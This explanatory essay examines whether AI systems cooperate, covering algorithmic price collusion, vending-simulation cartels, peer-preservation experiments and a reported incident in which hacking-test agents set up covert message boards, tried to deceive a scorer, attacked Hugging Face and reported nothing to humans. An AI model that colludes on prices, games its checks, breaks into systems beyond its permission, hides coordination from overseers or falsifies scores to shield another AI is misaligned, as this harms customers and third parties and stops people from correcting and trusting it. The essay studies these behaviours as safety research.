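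Software can react within minutes, so undercutting becomes less attractive. The stations can keep prices high without exchanging messages if each sees the other's price, expects a cut to start a price war and cares enough about future profits, as in the repeated trades between Ann and Ben. Economists call this tacit collusion. Drivers pay more, and *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) points out that colluding firms also sell less than they would in competition, so customers lose more than the firms gain.

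Economists measure how far prices have moved towards monopoly by comparing profits with two benchmarks. Competitive profit is what two sellers earn when neither could immediately earn more by changing only its own price. Monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set both prices.

Profit index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If each station earns €140, the index is (140 − 100) / (150 − 100) = 0.8, so the stations have captured 80% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring. An index of 0 means ordinary competition, and 1 means the sellers earn as much as a monopolist. The index measures only profit, so a high value can come from collusion or from sellers that are bad at finding the most profitable price.

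### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues studied sellers that used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program improves a table of estimates by trial and error. Two sellers with equal costs chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. Each seller's table had a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices the two could have charged in the previous round, and a column for each price the seller could charge next. Each of the 3,375 cells held an estimate of the total profit that would follow, with later profits counting for less.

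1. The program finds the row for the previous round's prices. It either picks the price with the highest estimate or tries one at random. At first nearly all its choices are random, and later almost none are.
2. The two sellers' prices determine how much each sells and earns.
3. The program moves its estimate for the chosen price 15% of the way towards a new value, which is the profit it has just earned plus 95% of the best estimate in the row it has now reached.

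For example, suppose the old estimate is 5, the program earns 0.3, and the best estimate in the new row is 6. The new value is 0.3 + 0.95 × 6 = 6, so the estimate rises to 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 = 5.15.

Such a table can lead the program to punish a competitor for undercutting it. If the highest estimate is for a high price after both sellers charged high prices, but for a low price after the competitor charged a low one, the program will respond to undercutting with a price war.

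The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, almost all of which continued until both programs' choices had settled. With two sellers, the profit index averaged 85%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, although more experimentation raised the three-seller figure to nearly 75%. In early laboratory studies, people often colluded tacitly in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in fours. Some later studies found that groups of three or four people could do about as well as the programs.

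In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. To find out what kept prices high, they forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the other cut its own price in response by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. Both then gradually raised their prices, usually returning to the old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price lost money by doing so.

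When a program was forced to make a small price cut, it lowered its price further as soon as it regained control, although its competitor's price was still high. It had apparently learned that a price war would follow. No program learned the grim trigger strategy, which answers any price cut with permanently low prices. Because both programs sometimes tried prices at random, that strategy would have locked them into a price war almost immediately.

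These programs exchanged no messages, and nobody had told them to collude. A table of 3,375 numbers is probably too simple to hold a belief in a shared story. Their cooperation depended instead on long experience of each other, as it does among Harari's chimpanzees. The index also fell as sellers were added, which fits his view that this sort of cooperation does not extend to large groups.

### Are the high prices just a mistake?

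Two programs might charge high prices because they have never properly tested low ones. Customers would still overpay, but the programs would not be cooperating, and a seller that experimented more could take those customers. Some evidence supports this objection. In 2008, the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and ignored the future. A program without memory cannot punish a price cut, so those results look more like poor learning than collusion.

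Calvano and colleagues tested whether the same explanation fitted their programs. When they removed the programs' memory, profits were only a little above the competitive level. When they made the programs give much less weight to future profits, the index fell from more than 80% to 16%. About 12 of those 16 points could come from the list of allowed prices, which did not include the exact competitive price.

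They also calculated the best possible reply to each program's final strategy. In the setting they studied most closely, both programs were playing their best reply in about half of the sessions. On average, a program lost only 0.2% of its profit by not doing so, so it typically had little to gain by changing its strategy. Sessions with harsher punishments also tended to have higher profits. Together with the forced price cuts, these results are strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude, at least in this simulated market.

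The programs learned slowly, however. With typical settings, the sessions took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That is about 19 months at one price change a minute, or more than 2,300 years at one a day. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few companies would let a program charge random prices for even a few months. Calvano and colleagues also left open whether a competitor could exploit a program while still learning.

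### Language models that set prices

A language model needs no such training, because the text it learned from already includes a great deal about business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pairs of GPT-4 agents that set prices in the same simulated market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent could see up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, as well as notes it had written earlier. Its instructions told it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could not send messages and were not told that their competitor was an AI.

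The researchers did 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions that differed by only a few lines. The first set repeated the goal and warned the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices were above the competitive level with both sets, but clearly higher with the first, which brought profits close to the monopoly level.

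The mention of lower prices did not give the agents new information. Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first version whether undercutting a competitor typically increases sales, and the agents answered yes all 20 times. A business owner who read both versions would probably not guess that one would cost customers more.

The researchers later told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits, which in theory should make collusion harder. In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship. The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds, and the index is calculated with the formula above.

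| Model and instructions | Price | Profit per seller | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0 |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, the same but told to prefer earlier profits | 1.69 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, told not to undermine profitability | 1.79 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.75 | 1 |

Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits barely changed prices, but it made their notes more likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future. GPT-5.2 earned less on average than GPT-4 did with the same instructions, so newer models do not necessarily collude more. But GPT-5.2's median profit was 29.19, an index of 0.60, so a minority of poor runs probably pulled its average down.

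Fish and colleagues tested whether the GPT-4 agents kept prices high to avoid a price war. They went back to early rounds of the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Its price rose by an average of 0.039, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, which could have affected its choice but can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

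The evidence of punishment is weaker than it was for Q-learning. If a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the first version of the instructions cut its own by only about 1 cent in the next round, and one with the second version by about 0.2 cents. When the researchers paired an agent with each version, the one whose instructions mentioned lower prices charged less and earned more than its partner. Some of the high prices may therefore have come from caution rather than from an effective threat of punishment. Customers pay just as much while such prices last, but they may not last once a competitor prices more aggressively.

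Language models can also avoid competing by selling different products. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several products to supply. The firms divided the market, each concentrating on certain products, although they could not communicate directly.

### Auctions and financial trading

Bidders in an auction can collude against the seller by keeping their bids low. Fish and colleagues repeatedly had two GPT-4 agents bid for an item worth the same to both. The highest bidder won and paid its own bid, so competition should have pushed bids up to nearly the full value. Each agent's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when they mentioned that higher bids win more often. Each version had only 12 runs, but the difference was large.

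Traders could collude in a similar way. Suppose several funds know a share is worth more than its price. If they compete to buy it, their orders quickly push the price up and the opportunity disappears. If each of them buys slowly, the price stays too low for longer, and they earn more at the expense of the people selling. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which speculators using Q-learning programs kept their profits above the competitive level. Gary Gensler, who then chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, had also pointed to evidence of cooperation between machines in high-frequency trading.

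Collusion between traders could be harder to sustain outside a simulation. Petrol stations can see their competitors' posted prices, but a trader who sees a share price rise often can't tell who has been buying. The Q-learning programs also train slowly, which is a bigger problem in a market that changes while they learn.

### Cartels in a simulated vending business

Some AI agents explicitly agree on prices when they can message each other. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has observed this in a simulated vending machine business. In the basic test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, one agent runs the business for a simulated year, ordering stock, bargaining with suppliers, setting prices and paying daily fees. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

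The July 2026 contest included Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents knew that the others were AIs but not which models they were, because each used a human pseudonym. All three were buying drinks for $1.50. According to a TechCrunch passage quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately lowered its own price to $2.14.

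Sol could give up one cent of its 65-cent profit per bottle and undercut everyone who kept the agreement. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 had finished with an average of about $11,200 when it ran a business without competitors.

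These agents came from three rival developers and didn't know who their partners were. They could find a shared interest and state it, but they couldn't hold one another to the agreement, and unlike in CoopEval, no software enforced it. This benefited the machines' simulated customers.

Other Claude models have also formed cartels in Andon Labs' tests. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed one in the Arena that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fewer cartels with Opus 4.8, which also made less money. But the company's later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on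 it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

The agents' instructions put them under unusual pressure. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes a version that threatened to shut down all but the most profitable agents. The threat could encourage an agent to break the rules, but it also gave the agents a reason not to help each other, because a competitor's profit could get them shut down. They still formed cartels. There were few runs, though, and a model may treat a simulated cartel as a clever move in a game. The tests are better evidence that agents can think of price-fixing by themselves than of how often they would do it for a real shop.

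### What happened at German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became available.

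Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station might buy it because local business is improving, in which case its profits would have risen anyway. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted which stations would adopt from adoption at the headquarters level, since a national chain's decision depends less on local conditions.

In the 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that margins, the difference between a station's selling price and its costs, rose only at stations with local competitors. If the software had just been better at predicting what drivers would pay, margins should have risen at stations without competitors too. In places with exactly two stations, they found no change in margins when only one station adopted the software and a 28% rise when both did. A rise of that size would take a margin of 8 cents a litre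 to a little over 10 cents.

We would expect this pattern if the software reduced competition. But the researchers could not inspect the programs, so they could not tell whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts, as in Calvano's experiments, or whether designers had built them to avoid starting price wars. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, write only that the software "may have softened competition". Whatever the cause, software that predates modern language models probably raised the price of a real product.

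Many more companies now use AI to set prices. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found that AI's share of pricing jobs has grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that firms adopting AI pricing increased their markups faster. They also say that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have recently used generative AI for pricing. None of this proves these companies' systems collude, since better pricing can raise profits without cooperation.

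### What the law can reach

Competition law works best against sellers who make an agreement. Two managers who agree to fix prices and use software to do it have formed an ordinary cartel. Tacit collusion is much harder to prosecute. As Calvano and colleagues note, competition authorities usually pursue only explicit agreements, and programs that merely react to each other's prices don't make any. Their owners may not know that the programs are colluding. The economist Timo Klein warned in 2020, in a passage quoted by Fish and colleagues, that their ignorance could make such cases very difficult to prosecute. According to *Algorithmic collusion*, it is controversial whether self-taught collusion is legal and who is liable for it.

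The vending machine agents would leave better evidence, since an email proposing a minimum price looks much like an agreement. An authority would still have to decide whether a company has agreed to anything if its AI agent sent the email and no employee read it. Fish and colleagues report that a senior US Justice Department official said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that a company must understand how its pricing technology works.

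Several competitors may also buy software from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the supplier as the hub of a wheel and its customers as the spokes. The supplier could coordinate its customers' prices even if they never speak to one another. Their reasons for buying the software also matter, and an American law firm that Fish and colleagues quote warns clients not to adopt a program on the understanding that competitors also use it and that it will help stabilise prices.

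Lawmakers have mostly responded by asking for transparency. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that transparency was central to the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2024. It also features in the European Union's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, but as of April 2025 neither law addressed algorithmic collusion.

Transparency could make collusion easier if competitors as well as regulators can see the code, because programs could then check each other's commitments, as in a program equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2015 argument by the economist Bruno Salcedo that pricing algorithms will inevitably collude if they can decode each other from time to time, but consider its practical relevance controversial. The same law firm advises companies to keep their pricing algorithms secret, because a regulator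 might treat publishing one as communicating with competitors.

Asking pricing software whether it will collude is no substitute for inspecting it. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers. It said it would not, and called collusion illegal and unethical. A shopkeeper who believed that answer could still end up charging customers too much.

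## Have AI agents joined forces without being told to?

Nobody told the pricing programs to collude, but their owners had put them in a market with competitors, and Andon Labs had given its vending machine agents email. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test in which it intended every agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

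*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done. The records include the agents' written reasoning, which is the main evidence about their motives. The investigation and OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* came out on the same day in August.

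### How the agents found each other

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well an AI agent can hack. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with different tasks, and some had enough budget to run for days. The agents were allowed to use only the specified weakness and were told that any other approach would fail.

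Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be hacked in the required way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

On July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents in a service they all used to install software. It left a short request for help where they might see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages there. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one of them wrote in its reasoning. The agent that had started the board apparently didn't realise it had done so, and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

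It was only partly right, because other agents had started a less popular board about five hours earlier. OpenAI traces the habit to May, when an agent in training could not find a file it needed and left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI replaced the shared service on July 6, which erased all earlier messages, but agents were communicating again within about a day of the tests resuming.

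### A shared aim and a shared mistake

The agents with impossible tasks were all trying to get a passing score. They found a way to calculate the flag for any task without hacking anything, which took them less than four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood Research. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive this scorer.

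As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks. Hundreds of agents had organised themselves in response to a check that apparently did not exist. Their mistaken belief gave them a common problem but no particular reason to trust one another, so it looks only a little like one of Harari's shared stories.

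The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for a way to fool the scorer. Some agents thought the company's private data might reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10, one of them posted passwords it had found for Hugging Face accounts. The next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and another agent confirmed that it worked and shared the method. The share of agents on the board that had taken part in the attack soon rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

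The table shows the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain passwords or systems that the group could use | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
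| Because another agent had given them the job | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to hack | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

Most of the agents joined because they expected the attack to help with their own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. An AI system sorted these reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely. But the gap between the first row and the last is so large that it would remain even if the system had made quite a few mistakes.

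### How the group organised itself

About ten hours after the board started, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the agent that had started the board but a much larger remaining budget. The older agent sent it a file of notes so that it could continue the research. Nobody appointed the new agent as an organiser, but it became the group's most active one. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. Still, it sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and other agents took the lead during the attack itself.

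In the designed teams that built a compiler and translated Bun, people had set the goal and provided the shared files and tests. The agents on the message board had to devise nearly all of this themselves. They labelled messages as questions, answers or urgent warnings, and split large files into thousands of pieces. They sent about 37,000 messages to share information or ideas and about 19,000 to ask for something.

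Some of their inventions caught on slowly. One agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but no one left a message there. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time it spread. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages with a code that others could check. By July 13, at least 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. A later set of agents found the board and adopted the same method, so the practice outlasted the agents that introduced it.

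Working together also let the agents learn things that none could have learned alone. An agent normally stopped running once it submitted its work, so it could not see what the scorer did next. Some agents therefore left behind small programs that would report to the board after the agents had stopped. Several others helped one volunteer prepare such a program, and its report revealed part of the command that ran the scorer. The volunteer could not benefit from this information, but agents that were still running could use it.

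To avoid damaging each other's work, agents could declare a HOLD on a shared file, claim ownership of it, or VETO a proposal. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up how long an agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

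The rules often worked less well than this. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied. Another found that its files had changed despite the hold it had declared, and wrote that someone reckless or malicious must have done it. The agents had no court and no way to expel a member, so the rules worked only as long as agents chose to follow them.

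### Sacrifices and refusals

Some experiments could crash the agent that ran them or destroy the program it needed for its own task. The main organiser assigned recruiters to find volunteers, usually among agents with little budget left. In one early case, an agent agreed to run an experiment that might stop it permanently and promised to report the result. It never posted again, and within ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

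Many volunteers had little to lose. An agent that had already seen its calculated flag believed the scorer would find this in its record and fail it whatever it did next. Recruiters used this as an argument. When one agent tried to put off an experiment it had promised to run, another told it that its score was already worthless, while the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent seems to have given in, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment. The agent that had first proposed leaving reporting programs behind removed its own program shortly before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

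The agents made sacrifices, but they usually weighed them against their own chances first. The clearest examples of help with no prospect of repayment are small. Agents passed on their notes as their runs ended and answered questions unrelated to their own tasks. The investigators noticed no agents that took the group's help while trying to avoid contributing. In the laboratory games, by contrast, most of the recent models defected when they met a partner only once. However, posting a discovery on the board took an agent very little effort and did not lower its score.

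Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed their behaviour much. One agent reasoned, "Task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators describe only one that refused to take part, after concluding that the activity was malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's computers but kept exploring the company's systems. When one agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of some private data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent obeyed.

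No agent is known to have told a human. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not part of their task or that they had no way to do it, and did not look for one. Others posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

For the safety buffer, this silence is at least as worrying as the attack. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance of all of them staying silent would have been 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Either each agent's chance was far lower than 1%, or the agents were not deciding independently. Each agent's chance may have been low because nobody had asked the agents to report on each other or given them an obvious way to do so. An AI system whose job is to report misconduct might behave differently.

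Human oversight did not make up for the agents' silence. On June 27, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier group of agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI detected suspicious activity from the July group on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Investigators could read most of the messages afterwards because the agents wrote in English, though heavily abbreviated. Other research suggests that models can sometimes pass information to each other in ways that human readers would miss.

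### How far to trust the evidence

Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long records, too many to read themselves, so they used instances of GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. About 5% of the attackers ran on the same model. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had deliberately given a malicious change to Hugging Face's software a harmless-sounding description. They did not catch Sol lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. They also suspect that it exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

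OpenAI chose which dates *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* covered and could remove confidential information from it. One reader who commented on the forum version called these terms extremely restrictive and argued that investigators of serious incidents should have editorial independence. The investigators accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment, and they say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The broad facts are reasonably secure because they come from the messages themselves, but claims about why agents acted as they did are less certain.

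### Partners, copies or competitors for the same prize

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the incident as proof of real cooperation. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), he described a "culture of emergent cooperation" that included self-sacrifice, and argued that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than people, who have historically been very bad at it. The agents' speed is hard to dispute, but it is not obvious that they coordinated better than people. Most of Harari's history is about people who coordinated well enough to build empires. The agents allowed 40 seconds for objections, spent days deceiving an imaginary scorer, and by July 13 still had not found the general method of cheating they wanted.

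Running the agents again without the message board would be the best way to rule out a shared cause, as when rain makes everyone open an umbrella. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this, and the company says that even its own researchers can no longer use the main model. The messages are a fair alternative. One agent continued from another's notes, substitutes replaced the owners of shared files, and hundreds of agents changed what they were doing after a discovery was posted on the board. They were clearly responding to one another, so this was at least coordination. Some agents also volunteered to run experiments that helped others at some risk to their own tasks, and those experiments meet the definition of cooperation too.

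Still, about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Their similarity probably made coordination much easier. Agents often understood cryptic messages at once, perhaps because the sender had the same training and a similar task, and several had the same idea independently. The similarity may also explain why so few objected. If one instance could persuade itself that the attack was acceptable, the same reasoning would probably convince the others.

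On the message board, agents with the same training divided the labour because they had different tasks and budgets and had received different messages. Their similarity does not explain this, because copies that merely behaved alike would all have done the same job, as the 16 agents in the compiler project did when they all fixed the same fault in their compiler.

This matters for the safety buffer because it shows that people can't rely on instances of one model to check each other independently, even when they start with separate tasks and no approved way to communicate. It provides much less evidence about systems from rival companies, since the other 5% of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also made. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards too, but neither their report nor OpenAI's describes agents from different developers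 joining the same group. The incident therefore somewhat supports Drexler's advice to use AI systems with different histories.

A reader commenting on Cotra's personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence, offers a simpler explanation, that perhaps the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks and communicating helped. The reasons in the table fit this well: each agent was trying to pass, a trick that fooled the scorer for one would probably work for all, and no agent's success lowered another's score. In this respect the group was more like a team with a common goal than traders with conflicting interests, and its members had much less reason to betray each other than Ann and Ben had.

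If this explanation is right, a designer might prevent such cooperation by rewarding agents for outperforming each other, because an agent that shared a discovery would then be helping its rivals. Neither investigation tested this, and it would be hard to arrange in ordinary work, where people usually want every agent to succeed. Even agents with opposite jobs can have a shared interest if they are scored on the same result. For example, if a company rewards both a programming agent and its reviewer whenever an automated test accepts the program, both benefit from fooling the test.

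Cotra herself calls the incident a major warning shot. Whatever the agents' motives, hundreds of them did serious damage that probably none would have done alone. So shared incentives can be enough to defeat the buffer, even if AI systems have no loyalty to one another.

### Nobody told them to, but training may have

The agents' original instructions did not tell them to cooperate, but once they found the board, they received requests and assignments from other agents, which some may have treated as instructions. A quarter of the agents in the table gave an assignment as one of their reasons for joining the attack.

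Training also prepared the agents to cooperate without being told to. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide work among subagents and exchange information through an official tool. The company thinks that some models carried this habit over to situations where the tool was unavailable. In rare cases during training, agents used improvised channels, and training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

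The agents cooperated without being asked to, but their training may have encouraged it. An agent trained to work in a team may look for one even when told to work alone, especially if it is stuck. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when their tasks were harder and when they had more room to reason.

In a later test, models were over 100 times less likely to break into systems they had no permission to use when they ran with the software and standing instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This suggests that the July behaviour was far from inevitable, but the test measured break-ins rather than cooperation, so it doesn't suggest that agents would stop communicating. OpenAI describes its experiments of this kind as preliminary.

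### Models that protect other models

The Hugging Face agents had no duty to report on each other. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), researchers led by Dawn Song at Berkeley gave models something closer to that duty. They tested whether models would protect another AI system from being shut down, using eight models from American and Chinese developers, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

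A typical trial goes as follows.

1. The model under test, called the critic, has to score 20 answers from another AI agent.
2. It comes across a summary of its past work with that agent, which gives the relationship a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.
3. It learns that the agent will be shut down if its result falls below a certain level. The answers are bad enough to fail.
4. The researchers check whether the critic reports the true result.

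In some other trials, the critic could change a setting that controlled the shutdown. In others, it had to clear a server that held the other agent's weights, and could secretly copy them elsewhere. The researchers also compared how critics behaved when told that people were monitoring them and when told that nobody was. The prompt never mentioned protecting the other agent, Song told Fortune for *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

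All eight models protected the other agent in at least some trials, and did so more often when the past relationship was good. According to Gizmodo's *LLMs will protect each other if threatened, study finds*, Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a trusted partner 99.7% of the time, but rates varied greatly between models and situations. GLM 4.7 was most likely to inflate a score. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused the task openly, for example because they considered the shutdown unethical. An open refusal is inconvenient but much less dangerous than a false score, because people know that something is wrong.

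*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), an independent replication published on LessWrong, repeated the experiments with five of the eight models. The effect of a good relationship appeared again in most situations, but its size was less reliable. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original researchers also got different results from those they had published when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. The replication covered only the behaviours for which the first study had found a statistically significant effect, which is a sensible use of a small budget but leaves out the cases where models behaved well.

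The researchers suggested that the models might imitate the way people protect those they care about, have a general aversion to harming other agents, or feel something like "AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026). The replication tested the solidarity explanation by replacing the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models in this comparison protected the human about as often as they protected the AI, with no significant difference. Loyalty to other machines therefore seems an unlikely explanation, although the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

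More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective of its partners, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less protective. Within the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected their partners more than larger models did. When Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions, its written reasoning almost always acknowledged the conflict and gave a justification, so it had not simply misunderstood the task. Another AI model scored many of the transcripts in both studies, and the replication's researchers checked only a sample of its scores by hand.

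These trials also differ from the Hugging Face incident because the critic protects an agent that has not asked for help and does nothing in return, so there is no bargain. AI checkers can still fail as a safety buffer without one, just as an audit can fail because the accountant feels sorry for the firm. If the critic is lenient because it has been told that a low score will hurt someone, developers might reduce the problem by not telling it what the score is for, which would be much easier than breaking up an alliance between AI systems.

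## Can AI systems cooperate in very large numbers, as humans do?

The message board in OpenAI's test connected about 1,200 agents, and nearly all of those that joined the attack were copies of one model. Harari's theory is about millions of strangers who may share little except a currency, a law or a religion. Researchers have tested parts of the theory on simulated groups of up to 1,000 agents. In early 2026, a social network for AI agents provided a much larger and messier test.

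### How agents settle on a convention

A convention is an arbitrary habit that works because other people share it, such as driving on the right. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language models can form one without a leader. The main experiments used groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model.

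1. Software picks two agents at random and gives each a list of the same ten letters in random order.
2. Each agent chooses a letter without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ.
3. Both agents learn the result. Each has a record of only its last five encounters.

The agents were instructed to maximise their own points, with no mention of a wider group. The groups still ended up using a single letter. Three of the four models did so within 15 rounds, while Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of 200 agreed on a letter about as quickly as groups of 24.

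In a version with two letters, agents running on Llama 3.1 kept their letter after 99.4% of first encounters that matched and switched after 97.3% of those that didn't. When one letter gets slightly ahead, agents using it match more often, so more of them keep it and its lead grows.

Barrie and Törnberg object that models may have learned about such experiments from published research. That could explain why the agents used this strategy, but not how they agreed on a particular letter, because the research gives no reason to prefer one.

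Common training can sometimes produce agreement without any interaction. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, because nearly every instance preferred A before it had met anyone. This is closer to many individuals reacting alike than to a convention. With only Q and M to choose from, single agents picked each letter about half the time, but groups still tended to settle on M. The preference appeared only after a few encounters. After two failed matches, a Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. A developer who tested new instances one at a time would have missed this preference.

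Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different letter, to see how many it took to change an established convention. Similar experiments with people put the threshold at about 25% of the group. For the language models, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The lowest figure came from Llama 3 70B in groups of 48, where 2% is a single agent. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter even when no such agents were added.

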